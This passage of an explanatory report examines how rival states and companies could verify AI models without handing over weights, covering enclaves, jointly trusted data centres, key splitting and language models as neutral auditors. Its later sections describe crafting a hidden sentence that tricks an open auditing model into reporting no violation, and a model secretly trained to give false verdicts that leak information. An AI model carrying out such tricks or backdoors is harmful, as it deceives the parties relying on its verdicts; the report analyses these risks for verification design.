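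OPAQUE has published little evidence that outsiders can use to check whether its exchange works on real hardware. It says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and, separately, on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. But the public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program as one ordinary process on one computer, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The public test suite's 91 checks all pass, but they test the protocol's logic on synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of AI chips. A developer would have to run separate tests on the machine it planned to use.

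OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. If others confirm this, developers could compare the software with its source code, which AVERI could not do with Google's operating system. However, the standard inherits the enclave's weakness to physical attack. Help Net Security notes that a signature is equally valid whether it was made with an authorised key or with one that an attacker extracted from the hardware. OPAQUE refers users to the research on such attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem. The danger is greater here than in a large public cloud because the customer, from whom the standard is supposed to protect the weights, may own the building and the servers.

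### How much trust is left

In the AVERI run, the participants no longer needed a neutral host that could read both assets, but they still had to trust several organisations.

| Party | What it could do if dishonest or careless | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and Nvidia | Certify a fake chip or lose the secrets that identify a real one | Security researchers, perhaps long afterwards |
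| Google, as author of the inference code | Include a hidden way to copy the questions | Nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code |
| Google, as cloud operator | Attack its own server physically, or switch it off | A shutdown would be obvious; a physical attack might leave no sign |
| Google, as verifier | Approve a false attestation report | An evaluator that checked the chip's signature itself |
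| OpenMined | Leave a flaw in PySyft | Anyone with the skill to review the open-source code |
| AVERI | Leak the questions or misjudge the answers | Another evaluator with access to both |

For preventing accidental leaks, the pilot is a much better substitute for a custodian than it looks from the table, where Google appears three times. Questions sent through an API can end up in a training set by mistake. In the pilot, a leak to Google would probably have required someone to write a back door, falsify a report or attack a server, unless the software had a serious flaw. A company would find it hard to explain any of these deliberate acts as a mistake. Accidental contamination seems to be at least as common as cheating, so this is a substantial gain even for evaluators who do not fully trust Google.

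An enclave also comes closer to solving the deletion problem than an ordinary host does. It destroys its memory key when it shuts down, which makes anything left on the machine unreadable. No usable copy remains if the chip works as described and the depositors have checked that the software never sends one elsewhere. Because the enclave is temporary, it does not accumulate many clients' assets as Mercor or Hugging Face did.

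The hardware does much less about unequal power. Either side can refuse to approve the other's code, and a developer can still decline the whole test. *Enabling External Scrutiny* acknowledges that OpenMined's system had until then always let model owners veto research, and suggests laws that would require companies to accept important studies. An enclave could make such a law less burdensome for developers, because they could comply without giving up their weights.

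The participants also had to accept Intel and Nvidia as neutral manufacturers. Google and Singapore's institute had little reason to object, but two hostile states would first have to find a chip they both trusted.

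## Rival states: proposals for a jointly trusted data centre

Two hostile states would have to agree on more than the choice of chip. Suppose the United States and China promised to limit the size of the models they train, or to test whether their most capable models could help someone make biological weapons. Each would want to check that the other was keeping its promise. A thorough check requires access to the other side's weights, code and training data, which neither government would send abroad.

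A neutral country could hold these assets only if each government believed it would resist the other's pressure and spies. A commercial cloud company has to obey its home government. An enclave would avoid both problems, but Nvidia is American, and Chinese officials could reasonably fear a back door in its chips, as American officials would with a Chinese chip.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how two rival governments could verify compliance with a bilateral agreement. It assumes that both want to cooperate but that either may cheat with all the resources of a state. One of its proposals is a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar idea in more detail. It is a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed,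 and it draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews.

### Repeating part of a training run

The data centre would check a state's account of what its computers have been doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to do this that needs much less computing power than the original training.

1. During training, the state's own data centre keeps a record that would let somebody else repeat the work. It contains the training data, the settings, the random seeds and copies of the weights saved at intervals, called checkpoints.
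2. Individual chips occasionally save a fingerprint of whatever part of the model is in their memory, which gives inspectors something to compare with the record.
3. The state sends the record to the trusted data centre, which starts from one checkpoint and repeats the training up to a later one.
4. The centre compares its result with the declared checkpoint and reports whether they match. The inspecting state learns nothing else.

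Baker and colleagues would choose the segments at random, so that a state could not prepare only the ones it expected to show. The state should also have to commit to the whole record beforehand. Scher and Thiergart describe an encrypted declaration that could do this. A state hands over its full account in encrypted form, cannot change it afterwards, and unlocks parts of it as talks progress.

A random sample is much more likely to catch large lies than small ones. Suppose a record has 10,000 segments and the centre repeats 100 of them, or 1%. If 5% of the segments are false, the chance that all 100 checks miss them is about $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. If only ten segments are false, the chance is about 90%. Random checks may be good enough to enforce a limit on training runs that occupy thousands of chips for months, the scale Baker and colleagues have in mind, but they would be useless for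 enforcing a ban on anything a state could do in an afternoon.

A matching segment also shows only that the record is consistent, not that it is true. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might report results it never computed, and that catching this takes further tests, such as looking for signs that a checkpoint has memorised the data it had supposedly just seen. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how well such tests would work against a determined cheat, and concede that it may be impossible to prove that only the declared history could have produced the weights. A state could also disguise one forbidden run as several permitted ones, each starting from the previous one's final weights. To prevent this, every run would have to begin with random weights that the centre can regenerate from a declared seed.

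A state could cheat even if the record is accurate. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs $10^{25}$ operations in theory may take $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. If a state claimed to have repeated calculations but hadn't, it could use the other $0.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations for something else.

The centre also checks only the training that a state declares. Both papers therefore combine the centre with ways of finding hidden computers, such as tracking chips from the factory, interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers.

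The same data centre could run safety tests on a finished model. Repeating part of the training would also guard against someone submitting a different model for testing, because the centre could compare the fingerprint of the tested weights with the fingerprint at the end of the verified run.

### Two states guarding one building

Scher and Thiergart propose making the centre trustworthy with more secure chips, a limit on outgoing data, and on-site staff who have little contact with the outside. Baker and colleagues, who call their version a trusted cluster, add that each state should control the safeguards that protect its own interests.

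| Task | Who does it | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Supply, secure and operate the computers | Inspecting state | The inspected state falsifies a match |
| Watch the operators and their screens | Inspected state | Operators read more than the two sides agreed |
| Block cables and radio signals | Inspected state | Hidden equipment transmits the weights |
| Search staff as they leave | Inspected state | Someone walks out with a storage device |
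| Limit and check outgoing data | Inspected state | Secrets leave along with the result |

In a jointly trusted data centre, the inspected state can guard against leaks itself and the inspecting state can guard against false results, whereas with a neutral custodian both depositors rely on the same staff for everything. A guard might still take a bribe. Baker and colleagues reply that a state already runs this risk in its own data centres. That is true, but it somewhat understates the risk, because the operators there do not work for a rival government.

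Chips are the hardest part. The inspecting state would bring hardware it trusts, but it may need to repeat some of the work on the same kind of chip the inspected state used. Such a chip could contain a back door that makes a false record appear to match. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways around this. The inspected state could convert its code to run on the inspector's chips, or the inspector could surround the suspect chips with processors and network equipment from suppliers it trusts. The inspector could also imitate the suspect chip in software, but one of their interviewees estimated that this would take about 10,000 times as much computing as normal running. At that rate, repeating 1% of a training run would take 100 times as much computing as the whole original run.

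A separate trusted cluster still looks much more practical than securing every AI chip a state owns. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The cluster can be small because it repeats only a sample of the work.

Baker and colleagues leave open which organisations should carry out the checks. The cluster's location would also matter a great deal. If it were in the inspecting state, that state's soldiers could seize the inspected state's model weights. If it were in the inspected state, soldiers there could seize only the inspecting state's computers, and the inspecting state would know at once. The cluster therefore seems safer in the territory of the state that owns the weights. Two states that inspected each other would then need two clusters, which would also avoid storing both countries' models in one building.

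In what they describe as rough estimates, Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of a mutually trusted data centre as medium and put its development time at one to six years. The wide range seems to reflect two ways of building such a centre. Guards, strict limits on data and isolated staff could make ordinary chips acceptable fairly soon, if both governments really wanted it. More secure chips would require less political will but could take years of research. Isolating staff gives only temporary protection, because an operator who goes home after a year still knows what they learned about the other state's methods.

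### How much a data limit protects

A cap on outgoing data protects model weights well because they are so large. If the centre allowed one gigabyte a day to leave, copying a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take 1,000 days. A thief who rounded each weight to half a byte could do it in 500, but the model would probably be out of date by then.

A limit of one gigabyte a day gives much less protection to small secrets. It allows about 11,600 bytes a second, and a page of text describing a training method takes up perhaps 3,000 bytes. The table compares that limit with a much stricter one, under which the centre may send out only 100 yes-or-no results a day, each carrying at most one bit.

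| Secret | Size | Time at one gigabyte a day | Time at 100 yes-or-no results a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 1,000 days | About 220 million years |
| A page describing a training method | 3,000 bytes | A quarter of a second | 240 days |
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | A few thousandths of a second | Under 3 days |

The encryption key is the most worrying entry, because if the rival had already stolen an encrypted copy of the weights, it would need only the 32-byte key to decrypt them.

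A centre that only reports matches doesn't need to send a gigabyte a day, so it could use the stricter limit. Anyone who used the match reports to smuggle out a key would have to send many false ones, and an honest state would notice because it knows that all its segments should match. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that if the inspected state knows which tests will run, it can often predict what the results should contain and check the outgoing data for anything extra. Safety tests need a looser limit because inspectors may want to read the model's answers. A state could reduce the risk of smuggling by having its own staff read the transcripts before release, but the staff would then learn the questions.

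### Precedents in arms control

Some of these safeguards come from nuclear inspections. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors have worked for decades under constant escort by the inspected country. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses cameras that show signs of tampering, and checks buildings during construction for hidden rooms and pipes. Scher and Thiergart also cite START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, under which inspectors continuously monitored the gates of missile plants. They propose similar monitoring of data centre entrances.

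Checking what leaves through the gates would work better for chips than for secrets. A rack of chips is almost as hard to hide as a missile, but a memory stick is easy to hide, and data can also leave over a network cable. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that the two states might also monitor network traffic together. Under their proposal, the states would build AI data centres away from military bases, so that inspectors had less reason to be near other secrets.

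Spying is still needed alongside inspections. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. A trusted data centre would probably depend on these agencies too, at least for finding undeclared computers.

The United States and China have so far agreed on something much more modest. At a summit that ended on 25 September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports.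 China's foreign ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

None of these accounts mentions either country inspecting or testing the other's models. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, adds that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not make clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The channel raises a small version of the custody problem, because a state that reports an accident with an unreleased model has to reveal something about the model. Khaleej Times quotes Trump as saying before the summit that he and China both wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", which does not suggest much interest in inspections.

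### Splitting the key or the model

A state might be more willing to deposit an asset under split custody, where no single holder can use it. The calculation for OPAQUE's key brokers extends to any number of holders.

Suppose that there are $n$ holders and that any $k$ of them can open the deposit. If a thief has an independent chance $p$ of obtaining each share in a given year, the chance of obtaining enough shares is

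$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{j} (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

Holders can also lose their shares, go out of business or refuse to cooperate. Once $n-k+1$ of them have done so, the deposit is inaccessible. If each has the same independent chance $p$ of failing in this way, the probability of losing access is the same sum, starting from $j = n-k+1$ instead of $k$. For both kinds of failure, the table uses the same invented 5% as the key-broker example.

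| Scheme | Yearly chance of theft | Yearly chance of losing access |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Two holders, both needed | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three holders, any two needed | About 0.7% | About 0.7% |

If using a key requires both of its two holders, theft becomes much rarer, but either holder's failure locks everyone out. Requiring any two of three holders makes both risks small, so it is the obvious choice for a company protecting a key from ordinary thieves.

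The choice is less obvious when one of the holders is the adversary. Suppose the American government split a key among itself, China and Switzerland, and any two shares could open the deposit. China would already have one share and would need to steal only one of the other two, so the risk of theft would rise from 0.7% to 9.75%. Switzerland could also give China its share, so the arrangement would still depend on the kind of neutral custodian that the two governments were unable to agree on. If only the United States and China held shares and both were needed, China would have to steal the American share, and the risk of theft would be 5%. Either government could then block access by refusing to cooperate, but a joint inspection needs both of them anyway.

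All these figures assume that the holders fail independently. If a flaw in shared software had a 1% chance each year of exposing every share at once, the risk of theft in the two-of-three scheme would rise from 0.7% to about 1.7%. Two colluding holders could open the deposit at any time.

Splitting a key protects a model only until somebody runs it. Scher and Thiergart discuss splitting the model itself between two data centres, each holding part of the weights, so that both have to take part in producing every answer. They propose this mainly for monitoring a model's use. A centre under international supervision would compute one essential layer, so nobody could run the model without the supervisors knowing. They estimate that this would take one to five years to develop.

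The state that holds the other layers would have a strong reason to replace the missing one. It could record the supervised layer's inputs and outputs, then train a substitute that behaves the same way. Scher and Thiergart recognise that the scheme fails if this is easy. The supervised centre would also learn little about what the model is doing, because it would see mostly intermediate numbers. They suggest also giving the centre the questions and answers and having it repeat a small fraction of the work in full. But this seems to require all of the weights, at least temporarily, which would undo the split.

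Secure multi-party computation would keep each state's assets on its own computers, but it is too slow for checking large training runs. Rajore and colleagues found that it slowed Llama2-7B's answers by a factor of 232. If it slowed training as much, repeating 1% of a run would take more than twice as long as the original run. The efficient versions also require the parties to follow the procedure honestly, which rival states are unlikely to do. Even a perfect version would not show whether a state had entered its real model.

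### A language model as the intermediary

Multi-party computation also requires the two sides to write the task as an exact mathematical function. Many questions an inspector might ask, such as whether a set of documents describes work on a weapon, do not fit that form. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model could read both sides' secrets and answer such questions.

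The team, all from Google, illustrate the idea with a classic cryptography puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires agree on a model and a prompt that asks which of two numbers is larger. They also agree that each may enter only a whole number of limited size, and that the only permitted answers are "first" and "second", with any other output kept inside the machine.

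The scheme needs a model that can do the task and that both sides trust. It must retain nothing between uses, and both sides must be able to verify what information can enter and leave. Shumailov and colleagues imagine building the model into a dedicated chip. Its users would X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, put it in an enclosure that blocks radio signals, and switch it off to erase its memory.

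They concede that all of this is only partly achievable today. Cryptographers can prove a protocol secure under stated assumptions, but nobody can prove that a language model has understood an ambiguous question. Existing AI chips add to the difficulty. According to Shumailov and colleagues, the enclaves on Nvidia's H100 and H200 do not keep data in the chip's own memory confidential, so operators would have to isolate the machine and restart it between uses.

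Somebody also has to run the machine. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a neutral host that every participant trusts, with an enclave to limit what the host can see. They argue that this requires less trust than a human intermediary, because the model's design and restrictions would prevent leaks even if no one could be assumed honest. That is a fair argument for two companies that trust the same cloud, but two rival states would still have to agree on the host and the chip.

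An open-source prototype, which its developers call an "auditor in a box", implements a simple version of the idea. The two sides sign a plan that specifies the inputs, every prompt and program, and exactly which outputs are allowed. An open language model then carries out the plan inside an enclave. In the worked example, a user uploads her chat messages and an AI company may ask only what percentage of them are about work. The software checks that the question is within the agreed scope, the model sorts the messages, and the company receives only the totals.

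The prototype has run its example plans from start to finish on real enclave hardware, so the parts work together. It is not yet secure, because anyone can log in as either side and read that side's data. No opponent has seriously tried to break it either.

An open model lets both sides see what they are agreeing to, but it also lets a state prepare to cheat. The state could run the model on its own computers until it found a sentence that reliably tricked the model into reporting no violation, then hide that sentence in its files. The developers suggest choosing at random among several models, so that one trick would have to work on all of them. Each side could also add a secret filter to look for such tricks. The filter would need tight limits on what it could send out, because the other side could not inspect it.

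A verdict that wrongly accused a government of breaking a treaty could be serious. The developers propose an appeals process in which the accused side submits further evidence to the model inside the enclave. A public log records each attempt, so that repeated attempts to get a better verdict are visible. They argue that a wrongly accused party will always have evidence to clear itself. This seems optimistic, because a state may have no document showing that something never happened.

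### What a rigged verdict could reveal

A secret model would be harder to trick than an open one, but the side that did not build it might suspect its rival of rigging it. Suppose an American model inspects Chinese training records and may report only "compliant" or "violation". Its builders could have trained it to falsely report a violation whenever the records mention a particular new training method. China would appeal and win, but the American government would have learned that China was using the method.

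A model could leak information this way, but not much. If it gave one verdict a week, it could reveal at most 52 bits a year, far too few for a page of text, let alone the weights. Each signal would also leave the builders with a failed accusation, so they could not use the trick often without arousing suspicion. The timing of a verdict can carry information too, so the machine should release every verdict at a fixed time.

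Whether 52 bits is acceptable depends on the questions. A government might not mind revealing a few minor facts, but a single bit could tell a rival whether an important project had succeeded. The inspected state would at least know the maximum size of the leak in advance, whereas there is no such limit on what a human inspector might remember.

In an online discussion of the prototype, one participant suggested using five models from auditing companies in five countries and releasing only the majority's verdict. If each model had an independent 5% chance of being rigged for the same purpose, the chance of a rigged majority would be about 0.1%. Two rigged models could still decide a close vote. Models trained on much of the same text might also make the same mistakes without being rigged.

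Scher and Thiergart instead propose that the two states build the model together. Their "evaluations bot" would test the other country's AI inside the trusted data centre, retrain it if necessary, and report only its conclusions. They estimate that AI systems could do such confidential work within one to four years, but warn that a model capable enough for the task may not be trustworthy. Joint development should make a back door less likely, but each government would have to show the other's engineers how it tests models, and those engineers could use what they learned to prepare their own models for the test.

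A state could also give an honest model false records. The participant who suggested the five models proposed connecting the model directly to the inspected data centre, so that it could retrieve records itself instead of relying on those the state chose to submit. This would make tampering harder, but it would also give the model access to far more secrets than the submitted records contain, and a flaw in its output limit would put all of them at risk.
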